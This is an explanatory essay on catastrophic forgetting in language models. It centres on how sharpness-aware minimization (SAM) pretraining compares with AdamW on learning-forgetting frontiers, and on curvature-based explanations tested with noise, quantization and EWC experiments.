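If the developer tried only one learning rate per model, the conclusion would depend on which rates they chose. At 0.0001, the two models look nearly the same. With 0.0001 for A and 0.0004 for B, A would seem to forget less, but only because it had learned less.

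To compare forgetting fairly, the developer needs a level of learning that both models can reach. Watts and colleagues find each base model's lowest fine-tuning loss and take the highest of these values as the threshold τ (tau):

τ = the maximum, over all base models compared, of each one's minimum L_FT

In the example, A's best fine-tuning loss is 2.62 and B's is 2.60, so τ is 2.62. For each base model, the developer takes the lowest pretraining loss among the runs whose fine-tuning loss is at most τ. That gives 3.80 for A and 3.56 for B. Fine-tuning raised A's pretraining loss by 0.40 and B's by 0.14, so B has forgotten 1 − 0.14/0.40 = 65% less than A.

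The percentage depends heavily on the threshold. If the developer accepts a fine-tuning loss of 2.71, both models can use the lower learning rate of 0.0001. A's loss then rises by 0.06 and B's by 0.05, so B forgets only 17% less.

The threshold also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If the developer adds a third base model whose best fine-tuning loss is 2.71, τ rises to 2.71 and B's advantage drops from 65% to 17%, although A and B haven't changed. Because τ is always the lowest loss the weakest learner can reach, that model has to use its most aggressive useful setting, where forgetting is usually steepest, while the others may be able to use gentler settings. This tends to produce large percentages, but the comparison is still fair, because a developer who wants that much learning would see that much forgetting.

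Forgetting can be measured by the rise in pretraining loss or by its final level. At the threshold of 2.71, B has the smaller rise but ends at 3.47, which is worse than A's 3.46, so a developer who has to use the fine-tuned model would prefer A. Rofin and colleagues define forgetting as the rise from the base model to the fine-tuned one, and percentages like the 65% above measure that rise. The frontier uses the final level, so a weak base model can't look good merely because its loss rose less.

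In practice, the rise in loss and the final loss can favor different optimizers. In the GPT-2 comparison by Geetika and colleagues, the runs with plain gradient descent started at a web-text loss of 3.185 and averaged 3.310 after fine-tuning on four datasets, a rise of 0.125. The AdamW runs started at 3.142 and averaged 3.304, a rise of 0.162. The gradient descent runs therefore showed less forgetting but a slightly higher final loss. Geetika and colleagues marked the gradient descent runs as not comparable because those runs started from a clearly weaker model.

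### Equal tokens, equal loss and equal compute

Holding the fine-tuning loss equal across models makes the second stage of training comparable. The developer also has to choose what to hold equal in pretraining, and each choice removes a different objection to the comparison.

In their main comparison, Watts and colleagues pretrain the SAM and AdamW models on the same number of tokens, so extra data can't explain a difference in forgetting. But at the smaller sizes, SAM ends with a somewhat higher pretraining loss than AdamW. Perhaps SAM just trains more slowly, and its models forget less because they are at an earlier stage of training. Springer and colleagues had found that AdamW models with less pretraining are also less fragile, so stopping AdamW early might work as well as using SAM.

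Watts and colleagues test whether SAM only delays training by comparing base models with equal pretraining loss. They pretrain with each optimizer on several token budgets, then plot each model's pretraining loss at τ against the loss of its base model. The SAM curve lies below the AdamW curve. If SAM only delayed training, the two curves would coincide, because a SAM model would behave like an AdamW model stopped at the same loss. Where SAM trains more slowly, it needs more tokens to reach a given loss, so the matched models have seen different amounts of text. Going by the findings on overtraining, the extra tokens should make the SAM model more fragile, which strengthens the result. When base losses are equal, the rise in loss and the final loss also rank the models the same way.

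Neither comparison accounts for the extra computation SAM needs to calculate two gradients per step, which matters to a developer with a fixed compute budget. An earlier workshop version of the paper by Watts and colleagues compares SAM and AdamW at equal computation by training the SAM models on half as many tokens. They write that SAM's frontiers were "often" competitive or superior, particularly for larger models and for longer pretraining relative to model size. This is a weaker claim than the one they make for equal tokens, where SAM was consistently better. The later version of the paper leaves out the equal-computation comparison.

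Comparing the models at equal compute rules out the possibility that SAM's advantage comes only from extra computation. But the SAM model then trains on half as many tokens, and shorter pretraining can itself reduce forgetting. Ruling that out also requires a comparison with an AdamW model trained on the same smaller number of tokens. Because the token budgets in these experiments double at each step, the equal-token comparison at the smaller budget already provides this. The two comparisons are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

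In all of the comparisons, AdamW uses the learning rate that gives it the lowest pretraining loss, and SAM uses the same rate without separate tuning. Watts and colleagues say this favors AdamW. That is true for pretraining loss, but neither optimizer's rate was tuned to reduce forgetting. An AdamW model with settings chosen to reduce forgetting might do better than the baseline here, and testing this would take a separate experiment on the learning rate.

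### What the losses can hide

The pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it may barely rise even when a model forgets much of one skill. If 1% of the validation tokens depend on a skill and the loss on those tokens rises by 1.0, the average rises by only 0.01. Two models at the same point on a frontier may therefore have forgotten quite different skills.

Benchmark averages have the same weakness. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. They check each question before and after further training and count those that go from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning. Afterward, it gets 15 of those 60 wrong but answers 15 others correctly for the first time. The average is still 60%, so it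 shows no forgetting, while their count gives 15%.

Some of those 15 changes will be lucky guesses that failed the second time. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such changes as

(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

where a_before and a_after are the model's accuracy before and after the further training. With four options and an accuracy of 0.6 both times, this comes to about 5%, which leaves about 10% as real forgetting.

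They applied this count to nearly 30 pairs of models. After instruction tuning, forgetting was low to moderate overall but higher for questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematics answers improved. An average over all subjects would have hidden these differences. Watts and colleagues don't break down their small models' results by subject, so a better frontier shows that SAM preserves more on average, but some kinds of knowledge could still suffer.

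A rise in loss also doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialized in code that answer an ordinary question and then continue with a program. Such a model may still contain the knowledge but have become worse at giving the answer in the expected form. Pretraining loss would rise with either kind of change, since it depends on the probability of the exact next token. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting even more broadly, as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data.

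The same caution applies to learning. A model with a lower loss on GSM8K text predicts written solutions better, but it doesn't necessarily solve more problems.

Results also vary by chance between runs. When Geetika and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 model on code with AdamW, the web-text loss rose by 0.137 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.076 over three runs. Small gaps between two frontiers could easily be noise. A frontier keeps the best of many runs, so one unlucky run affects it less, but a base model also looks better if it is fine-tuned more times.

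### A different measure for the larger model

Watts and colleagues also tested SAM on OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters. They still compared models at equal fine-tuning loss, choosing one level of learning for each dataset that they considered reasonable, but they now measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on ten benchmarks, which include school science questions, general knowledge and mathematics. They measured every fall from 43.2, the score of the AdamW base model. The SAM base model scored 42.9, so it is counted as having lost 0.3 points before fine-tuning begins.

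Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about than the loss on web text is. But a model that has forgotten everything still gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test, so its score stops falling at some point, while the loss can keep rising. Fine-tuning on mathematics may also raise a model's score on GSM8K, one of the ten benchmarks, which would offset drops on the other nine.

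Watts and colleagues report that SAM reduced forgetting by 31% in the larger model after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a mathematics dataset, and by 80% in a small model on StarCoder. These figures can't be compared directly, because the 31% is a reduction in benchmark points lost and the 80% is a reduction in how much the loss rose. The difference between them isn't evidence that SAM works less well in larger models.

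## How much less do small models forget when pretrained with SAM?

Watts and colleagues report that pretraining their small models with SAM instead of AdamW cut forgetting by up to 80%. The 80% figure comes from fine-tuning one model size on code after the longest pretraining run at that size. SAM gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting at all three model sizes, at every token budget and on all five fine-tuning datasets, but the advantage varied a lot.

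### The models

Watts and colleagues pretrained all the models on DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of filtered web text, using the OLMo architecture. They trained each model size on several token budgets, each double the previous one.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Peak learning rate, shortest to longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 200 to 3,200 | 0.003 to 0.001 |
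| 60 million | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 200 to 3,200 | 0.001 to 0.0003 |
| 150 million | 15, 30, 60, 120 | 100 to 800 | 0.001 to 0.0003 |

The main comparison uses 28 base models, one pretrained with AdamW and one with SAM for each of these 14 combinations of size and budget. The rest of the more than 80 pretraining runs vary the learning rate or its schedule, or use SAM only at the end.

In the main comparison, the learning rate warms up briefly and then follows a cosine decay for the rest of the run. Every base model, including those with small token budgets, was therefore fully annealed rather than taken as a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run.

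### The 80% figure

The headline result comes from the 60M model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on StarCoder, a code dataset. At equal fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and about 0.1 for the SAM model, so the SAM model forgot about 80% less. In perplexity terms, fine-tuning made the AdamW model about 65% worse at predicting web text and the SAM model about 11% worse.

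A rise of 0.5 is large for these models. The 60M base models all have pretraining losses within 0.15 of one another, regardless of optimizer and token budget. Fine-tuning the AdamW model on 10 million tokens of code therefore raised its loss by more than a sixteenfold increase in pretraining text had lowered it. Its loss on web text ended at about 3.9, no better than that of the 20M base models before fine-tuning. The SAM model ended at about 3.5.

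At this size, SAM produces a slightly worse base model but still a better final one. Because the base losses fall in a narrow range, SAM's can be at most 0.15 higher, and its loss rises by about 0.4 less during fine-tuning.

The 80% is approximate because Watts and colleagues give both rises to only one decimal place. In the workshop version, they add that the SAM models reached lower fine-tuning losses than any the AdamW models could reach, so SAM did not reduce forgetting by making the models harder to fine-tune.

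### Code and music against instructions

SAM helped most on StarCoder and MusicPile, and least on Tülu-3, the instruction-following dataset. Watts and colleagues suggest this is because Tülu-3 is closer to the web text the models had already seen. Their plots fit this explanation. For the 60M models with the longest pretraining, the Tülu-3 frontiers stay below a pretraining loss of about 3.8, while the StarCoder frontiers extend to about 4.5. Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 or GSM8K caused little forgetting with either optimizer, so there was little for SAM to prevent.

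*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026), a study of other models, supports the link between unfamiliar data and forgetting. It measured how much of a model's old text consists of tokens that are rare or absent in the new data. For Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the share was 34% when the new data was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. After training on 40 million tokens of each, the loss on other kinds of text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The ordering was the same for two other models.

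But the share of forgetting that a remedy prevents may not rise and fall with the total amount. Han and colleagues also tested their own remedy, and in Pythia-410M it prevented 56% of the forgetting after training on code but only 31% after Korean, where the model forgot far more. Watts and colleagues give a percentage for only one of their small-model results, StarCoder, so SAM's smaller gain on Tülu-3 could be a similar percentage of a much smaller amount of forgetting.

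### Longer pretraining and larger models

For the 60M models fine-tuned on StarCoder, the gap between SAM and AdamW widened as pretraining grew from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. The AdamW models became more fragile with more pretraining, as Springer and colleagues had found, and SAM counteracted this. Watts and colleagues report the same trend for the other model sizes and datasets.

The extra tokens may not be the only reason the gap between AdamW and SAM widens. Watts and colleagues retuned AdamW's learning rate for each budget, choosing from six widely spaced values, and the longer runs did best with lower rates. At 60M, the peak rate was 0.001 for the shortest run and 0.0003 for the longest. Their separate learning-rate experiments showed that a low peak rate by itself makes an AdamW model forget more, so some of the widening may come from SAM making up for a low rate. This doesn't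 affect the comparison at any one budget, because SAM used the same rate as AdamW.

To compare model sizes, Watts and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 800, so they trained the 20M model on 16 billion tokens, the 60M model on 48 billion and the 150M model on 120 billion. They found that SAM's advantage was larger at 60M and 150M than at 20M, especially on MusicPile and StackMathQA, and concluded that the benefit "may grow with scale". However, they don't report a further increase between 60M and 150M. The learning rate again changes with model size, from 0.003 for the smallest to 0.0003 for the largest, although larger models usually need lower rates. The results show that the advantage persists up to 150M parameters, but three sizes aren't enough to predict how large it would be in a model with billions.

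SAM's effect on the base model improved with model size. At 20M and 60M parameters, SAM gave a higher pretraining loss than AdamW for the same number of tokens. At 150M, according to the workshop version, it matched AdamW or did slightly better. At that size, using SAM would take more computation but would not make the base model worse.

### Does SAM just stop training early?

A model pretrained with SAM might forget less only because SAM trains more slowly, which would make the model similar to an AdamW model stopped early. In that case, a developer could get the same benefit with less computation by stopping AdamW early.

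The curves plot each fine-tuned model's pretraining loss, at a fixed level of learning, against its base model's pretraining loss. For the 60M models on StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, the fine-tuned AdamW models improved along with their base models until the base loss reached around 3.43. After that, they got worse as the base models kept improving. The fine-tuned SAM models kept improving up to the longest run, and at any given base loss they retained more than the AdamW models. The 20M and 150M models showed similar trends.

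This is good evidence against the early-stopping explanation. Stopping AdamW exactly at its turning point would give the best fine-tuned model AdamW could produce, but a SAM model with the same base loss would still have forgotten less.

The position of the turn is less certain. Each 60M curve has only five points, one for each token budget, and 3.43 is near the low end of the base losses, which only the longest runs reach. SAM might also have a turning point beyond 192 billion tokens. Watts and colleagues therefore describe SAM as delaying catastrophic overtraining rather than preventing it.

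### Giving AdamW twice the tokens

The workshop version compares SAM with AdamW at equal computation for every model size and dataset. At 60M parameters, for example, it compares SAM trained on 96 billion tokens with AdamW trained on 192 billion. Fine-tuning 11 such pairs of base models on five datasets gives 55 pairs of frontiers. SAM was only "often" as good or better, so AdamW must have done better in some of them, probably mostly with smaller models and shorter pretraining.

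In the curves at equal base loss for the longest 60M runs, AdamW had already passed its turning point on StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, so going from 96 billion to 192 billion tokens made its fine-tuned models worse. SAM was already ahead of AdamW at 96 billion tokens, so SAM with 96 billion also beats AdamW with 192 billion, for about the same computation.

The argument doesn't apply to shorter runs, where more text still helps AdamW. It also doesn't cover Tülu-3 and GSM8K, for which Watts and colleagues don't report a point where more text stops helping. In those cases, a developer might do better to use the extra computation to train on more text.

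### Combining SAM with protection during fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is an older method that reduces forgetting during fine-tuning by adding a penalty for moving each weight away from its value in the base model. The penalty is heavier for weights that matter more to the model's predictions on the old data, which EWC estimates from squared gradients on a sample of that data. Fine-tuning then minimizes

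L_new(w) + λ · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where L_new is the loss on the new dataset, wᵢ* is the base model's value for weight i, Fᵢ is the estimated importance of that weight, and λ (lambda) sets the overall strength of the penalty.

Watts and colleagues tested whether SAM adds anything to EWC, which might already prevent most of the avoidable forgetting. They used the 60M models pretrained on 192 billion tokens and estimated the weights' importance from about 6.5 million tokens. They tried five values of λ for each optimizer, and 10,000 was best for both. They then fine-tuned on StarCoder and MusicPile with twelve learning rates. SAM with EWC had a better frontier than AdamW with EWC on both datasets.

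So a developer who plans to use EWC still has a reason to start from a SAM model. Watts and colleagues say that the gains from SAM and EWC "stack", but this comparison doesn't establish how much EWC adds to SAM. They also don't report whether SAM alone beats AdamW with EWC. That would matter to someone deciding whether to change the pretraining, since EWC takes much less compute than a second gradient at every pretraining step. However, EWC requires some of the old data or a good substitute, which people who download a SAM model don't need.

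Han and colleagues tested a remedy that takes even less compute and needs no old data. It targets the output embeddings, a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to score possible next tokens. When a token never appears in the new data, every update pushes its score down slightly. The gradients are tiny but consistent in direction, and AdamW rescales them into full-sized steps. Han and colleagues raised a small constant in AdamW's formula, for this table only, so that weights with tiny gradients moved less. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned.

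Those percentages come from different models and datasets, so we can't use them to compare the remedy with SAM. They do show that a fine-tuning setting can account for a lot of forgetting. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with ordinary AdamW, and SAM's advantage might be smaller if the fine-tuning already included a remedy like this.

### One run of each model

For the small models, Watts and colleagues report no error bars and no repeat runs with different seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models. The 80% figure compares one SAM base model with one AdamW base model, so part of it could be luck.

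The overall direction is much harder to attribute to luck, because SAM did better at all 14 combinations of model size and token budget. If the optimizer made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, SAM would win all 14 about once in 16,000 tries. The five datasets add less evidence than they seem to, because each combination uses the same two base models for all five.

SAM may have had a small tuning advantage over AdamW. Watts and colleagues chose SAM's radius ρ after preliminary runs on small models, but they don't say whether they aimed for low pretraining loss or low forgetting. They tuned AdamW's learning rate only for low pretraining loss, although a higher peak rate would have made the AdamW models forget less.

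Watts released the weights of the 20M model pretrained with SAM on 64 billion tokens (*OLMo-20m-64B-sam-cosine*), so anyone can fine-tune it again. Estimating the variation between base models, however, would require new pretraining runs.

### How close are these models to real ones?

These models were trained on 100 to 3,200 tokens per parameter, 5 to 160 times the rule of thumb of 20. Developers now often use ratios this high for small models meant to be cheap to run. Llama-3-8B had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, OLMo-2-7B a little under 600, and OLMo-2-1B about 4,000. The 80% result came at 3,200, which is high but within the range of released models. SAM's advantage was smaller at a few hundred tokens per parameter, and there are no results below 100.

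The ratios are also rough because the size labels seem to leave out some weights. In the model labeled 20M, each of the vocabulary's about 100,000 tokens has a row of 256 numbers, so a single embedding table holds almost 26 million weights. Counting every weight would lower the ratios, most of all for the smallest model.

These experiments differ from practice more in model size than in the ratio of training text to parameters, and the effect of that ratio may depend on model size. When Li, Gai and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW, the ranking after fine-tuning reversed at a much lower ratio in larger models. If fragility follows that pattern, SAM could become useful at a lower ratio in large models than these experiments suggest.

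Small models may also forget more through their embedding and output tables than large models do, because these tables make up more of the model. In the 60M model, one embedding table has 53 million weights, well over half of the total. In OLMo-2-1B, the corresponding table holds at most a fifth of the weights. When Han and colleagues trained five models on Korean, between 31% and 51% of the forgetting came from the part of the output table with the smallest gradients, mostly rows for tokens that were rare in the new text. Watts and colleagues did not test which weights SAM protects.

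## What does SAM change about the minimum, and does that explain the result?

The frontiers show that SAM models forget less, but they don't show why. Watts and colleagues expected SAM to work by lowering the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction that fine-tuning later moves the weights. They tested this on their 60M models, and the results only partly support this explanation.

### Half the squared distance times the sharpness

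Let w be the weights at the end of pretraining and Δ (delta) the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them. If the changes are small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new pretraining loss:

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + g·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

The term g·Δ, where g is the gradient at w, is the same linear term that SAM uses to choose its uphill step. The last term adds the effect of curvature. ΔᵀHΔ multiplies the changes in each pair of weights by the matching entry of the Hessian H, then sums the results over all pairs.

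After long pretraining the gradient is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the slope term. Forgetting is then

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ½·ΔᵀHΔ = ½·‖Δ‖²·κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance fine-tuning moved the weights, and κ (kappa), the directional sharpness, is ΔᵀHΔ divided by ‖Δ‖². It is the curvature of the pretraining loss along the line from the base model to the fine-tuned one. With a single weight, the formula reduces to the ½·a·d² from the example of the two valleys.

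Suppose fine-tuning moves two base models by the same squared distance of 4, and the directional sharpness is 0.25 in one and 0.05 in the other (all invented values). The pretraining loss then rises by ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the first and by ½ × 4 × 0.05 = 0.1 in the second. These match the two rises that Watts and colleagues found on StarCoder, so a fivefold difference in sharpness would be enough to explain the 80% reduction if the distances were equal.

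Before the work on language models, *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used the same expansion for networks that learn tasks in sequence. It replaced κ with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the maximum curvature in any direction, to get an upper bound on forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied this bound to language models fine-tuned on two tasks in sequence.

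The largest eigenvalue leaves out the direction in which the weights move, which matters a great deal. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) trained networks on one task and then on different second tasks. Networks with the same starting point, and so the same starting curvature, forgot very different amounts depending on the second task, so the starting curvature could explain only part of the forgetting. Using κ allows for this, because a different second task moves the weights in a different direction and by a different distance.

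### Where the argument could fail

SAM can't target κ directly, because the direction of fine-tuning is unknown during pretraining. It lowers curvature more generally, and a lower average doesn't guarantee lower curvature in the direction fine-tuning takes. Suppose one base model has curvatures of 10, 1 and 1 along three directions, and another has 4, 4 and 1. The second model has the lower trace and the lower largest eigenvalue. But if fine-tuning moves the weights along the middle direction, the second model has a sharpness of 4 and the first has a sharpness of 1.

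Fine-tuning may also move the weights too far for the expansion to be accurate. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* concedes that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far.

For very small moves, the slope term can outweigh the curvature term, because the slope term grows with the distance and the curvature term grows with its square. If the slope along the fine-tuning direction is 0.01 and κ is 0.25, the slope term is larger at distances below 0.08. At a distance of 2, the slope contributes 0.02 and the curvature 0.5. So dropping the gradient is safest for long moves, while the expansion is most reliable for short ones. Only measurements can show whether real fine-tuning falls in a range where both approximations are reasonable.

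### Does the formula predict how much a model forgets?

Watts and colleagues checked the quadratic formula on 60M models fine-tuned on StarCoder, using both optimizers, all five token budgets and a range of fine-tuning learning rates. For each run, they used the actual change in the weights to compute the loss predicted by the formula, then compared it with the observed loss.

The formula usually overestimated forgetting. Its predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates, which move the weights only a little, but increasingly too high at larger ones. They were also close for models with little pretraining and much too high for those with a lot. At the same budget, the formula was more accurate for SAM models than for AdamW models.

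An overestimate is not surprising for large moves, because a parabola keeps getting steeper, while a language model's loss doesn't rise without limit in practice. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.5, so the loss has to level off somewhere unless the model puts high probability on the wrong tokens.

Earlier evidence on the formula is mixed. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested it on small image classifiers and found that the second-order term gave a stable estimate of forgetting over a fairly wide region around the starting weights. Springer and colleagues, working with small language models, found the opposite error, with the loss rising well above the Hessian's prediction. Their formula used the trace, which describes random changes. If fine-tuning tends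 to move the weights in directions that are sharper than average, a formula based on the trace would predict too little forgetting even where one based on κ predicts too much. That would reconcile the two findings, but neither group tested it.

Watts and colleagues treat the prediction as a rough upper bound on forgetting and argue that lowering it should reduce forgetting. This works well when the bound is close to the true value but guarantees little when the bound is far above it. For example, if the formula predicts a rise of 2.0 and the true rise is 0.5, halving κ at the same distance lowers the prediction to 1.0. That is still twice the original true rise, so the true rise might fall by half, by less or not at all.

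The formula overestimates forgetting most for the AdamW models with the most pretraining, which are also the models that SAM improves on most. So in the comparison behind the 80% figure, curvature at the base model's weights poorly predicts how much the AdamW model forgets. The formula may still rank the two models correctly, but it probably exaggerates SAM's advantage because it overestimates forgetting more for AdamW than for SAM.

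The prediction's better fit for SAM has two possible explanations. SAM may produce valleys that stay parabolic further from the minimum, which would be useful in itself. Or the prediction may be closer simply because the SAM models forget less, which leaves less room for error.

### Is the SAM model flatter, or did it move less?

Watts and colleagues also measured the directional sharpness κ directly, again after fine-tuning on StarCoder. It rose with the number of pretraining tokens for both optimizers, which fits the finding that longer pretraining makes models more fragile. With SAM, it rose more slowly and was lower than with AdamW at every token budget.

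For StarCoder, at least, SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took, so it didn't flatten the loss only in directions that fine-tuning never takes. Watts and colleagues measured this on only one dataset and at one fine-tuning learning rate, 0.0004. They don't report κ for Tülu-3, where SAM helped least. If flattening explains the results, the formula should also account for the smaller gain there, through a smaller difference in sharpness, a shorter distance or both.

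From the lower κ, they conclude that SAM's advantage comes from flattening "rather than from any reduction in the fine-tuning step size". That doesn't follow from κ alone. Forgetting in the formula is half the product of κ and the squared distance, and they never report the distances. In the earlier example, κ fell from 0.25 to 0.05, which lowered forgetting from 0.5 to 0.1. But if κ had only halved to 0.125 and the squared distance had fallen from 4 to 1.6, forgetting would also have fallen to ½ × 1.6 × 0.125 = 0.1. κ falls in both cases, but in the second, more of the improvement comes from moving less.

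There are reasons to expect models fine-tuned at the same learning rate to end up similar distances from their starting weights. AdamW rescales gradients, so a flatter loss doesn't automatically lead to smaller steps. Springer and colleagues also found that the distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model had been pretrained. But they compared models pretrained with the same kind of optimizer. Even with steps of equal size, one model can end up further away than another if its steps keep pointing the same way instead of partly cancelling out.

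The 80% figure also compares the models at equal fine-tuning loss, so their learning rates may differ. If the SAM model reached that loss with a 30% lower learning rate, and distance is proportional to learning rate, its squared distance would be about half as large. Watts and colleagues could check this by computing ‖Δ‖ for the fine-tuned models they already have on the frontier. They could also rescale each Δ to the same length and see which base model's loss rises more.

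They acknowledge that Δ itself depends on how the base model was pretrained. κ therefore describes a base model together with one fine-tuning run, so the same base model can have a different κ for each dataset.

### Changing the weights without fine-tuning

The formula depends on how the weights changed but not on what changed them. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses this to compare fine-tuning with gradients computed by backpropagation to fine-tuning with gradients estimated from losses at nearby weights. If both methods produce the same change in the weights, they cause the same forgetting. By the same reasoning, a flatter model should also withstand weight changes unrelated to learning a new task, and Watts and colleagues tested two such changes.

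In one test they added random Gaussian noise to the weights. They scaled the noise separately in each layer, so that its length was a fixed fraction γ (gamma) of the length of that layer's weights:

noisy weights = W + γ·‖W‖·Z/‖Z‖

where W holds the layer's weights and Z is a set of random numbers of the same shape. They used five values of γ, from 0.009 to 0.025, so the noise was between about 1% and 2.5% of the size of the weights. The pretraining loss rose less in the SAM models than in the AdamW models. The gap was largest at the highest token budgets, and the 20M and 150M models behaved in a similar way.

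This is better evidence for flattening than the measurements of κ, because the experimenter sets the distance. Both models move equally far relative to the size of their weights, so a shorter move can't explain why the SAM model loses less. A difference in how much the two models learned can't explain it either, since neither learns anything.

The noise test's weakness is that fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random. With tens of millions of weights, almost every random direction has close to the average curvature within each layer, so the test measures something like the trace of the Hessian, with each layer weighted by the size of its weights. It shows that SAM made the loss flatter on average, and the measurement of κ shows that the loss was also flatter along one real fine-tuning direction. Together they are fairly good evidence that flattening contributes to the result, but they don't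 show that it explains all of it.

The other test was quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, here 4 instead of the usual 16. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values before rescaling, so nearly every weight changes a little. In the 60M models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, this raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. At high token budgets, quantization did much more damage to the AdamW models, and the rise in loss with SAM was two to three times smaller. Watts and colleagues saw similar trends in 20M and 150M models, and later a benefit in a 1-billion-parameter model.

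At 24 billion tokens, quantization raises the loss by 0.06 less with SAM than without it, so the quantized SAM model is better only if its loss before quantization was less than 0.06 higher than the other model's.

With SAM, the rise from rounding the weights is two to three times smaller, a reduction of 50% to 67%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning on StarCoder. If both figures are accurate, SAM protects more against fine-tuning on code than against rounding. SAM may have flattened the loss more in the directions that matter for fine-tuning than in others, or the SAM model's weights may also have changed less during fine-tuning. With one pretraining run per setting, the difference could also be partly chance.

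### Does sharpness depend on how the weights are scaled?

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) raises a well-known objection to explanations based on flatness. It considers networks with rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. In such a network, we can multiply all the weights in one layer by 10 and divide those in the next layer by 10 without changing any output, but the Hessian changes. The paper proves that this kind of rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a minimum as large as we like.

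A network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

so that any pair of weights whose product is 1 is perfect. With a = 1 and b = 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is about 100. The two networks give identical answers to every input, yet one is fifty times as sharp as the other.

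Language models allow similar rescaling. The models in Watts and colleagues' work use a unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of numbers together and passes the result through another layer of weights. Doubling one of the two sets and halving the weights of the next layer leaves the output unchanged.

Dinh and colleagues objected to the claim that flat minima make a network better on new data. Rescaling doesn't change any of a network's answers, so it can't change how well the network does on new data, and a measure that rescaling can change arbitrarily can't by itself explain that performance. Forgetting is different, because it depends on what happens when the weights change. Adding 0.1 to both weights in the example raises the loss of the first network from 0 to 0.02 and that of the second from 0 to 0.52. The size of AdamW's steps depends mostly on the learning rate and not on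 how large a weight already is, so the second network would be more fragile during fine-tuning, and the measure's dependence on scale reflects this real difference.

Measuring κ along the actual fine-tuning update therefore answers much, but not all, of the objection. Language models contain normalization steps that cancel the effect of the overall size of some of their weights. If this were true of all the weights in a model, doubling them would leave its outputs the same but reduce κ to a quarter of its former value. A developer could then double the fine-tuning learning rate, and AdamW would move the weights twice as far and produce models that behave exactly as before. The learning-forgetting frontier would be the same despite the lower κ.

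So a lower κ at one learning rate could partly reflect larger weights. The product of κ and the squared distance doesn't have this problem, which is another reason the distances would be useful. Watts and colleagues don't report the size of the weights either.

The noise test avoids this problem because its noise grows with the weights. In the two-weight example, raising each weight by 10% gives a product of 1.21 in both networks, and so the same loss. If the AdamW and SAM models had differed only in scale between layers, they would have been equally sensitive to this noise. They were not, so SAM must have changed more than the scale. Quantization usually works in the same way as the noise test, since most methods fit the spacing of the allowed values to the size of the weights.

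### Curvature and forgetting in larger models

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues at Meta (2026) study curvature in a model far larger than 60M parameters, using a method that takes less compute than working with the Hessian. They take the direction of the next training update and try longer and longer steps along it until the loss exceeds its starting value. If this first happens at a learning rate η (eta), they define the critical sharpness as 2/η. Finding η usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, critical sharpness fell early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and through mid-training. Directional sharpness in the 60M models also grew with more pretraining, so the rise isn't peculiar to small models.

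Kalra and colleagues then used the method to study forgetting. They computed the update from a mixture of mathematics and web text, and measured how far the weights could move along it before the loss on web text alone went up. They call the region where this loss stays low the pretraining basin. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for the other text and tasks they measured, so even a small step would leave the basin. Adding web text to the mixture lowered this sharpness. With about 70% web text, no single task limited the step much more than the others.

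They tested this by training on 1 billion tokens with various data mixtures and learning rates. MMLU scores held up best when the learning rate was low enough to keep the model in the basin, while GSM8K scores usually improved most outside it. The best compromise was a mixture with about 60% web text, close to the 70% they had estimated from sharpness measurements before any training. In a 7B model, then, measuring sharpness near the base weights helped predict what later training would damage.

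The result also suggests why flatness might help learning as well as retention. If a model learns the most mathematics by moving beyond the basin, a wider basin would let it learn more before it starts to forget. Kalra and colleagues did not compare flat and sharp base models, so their experiment can't confirm this.

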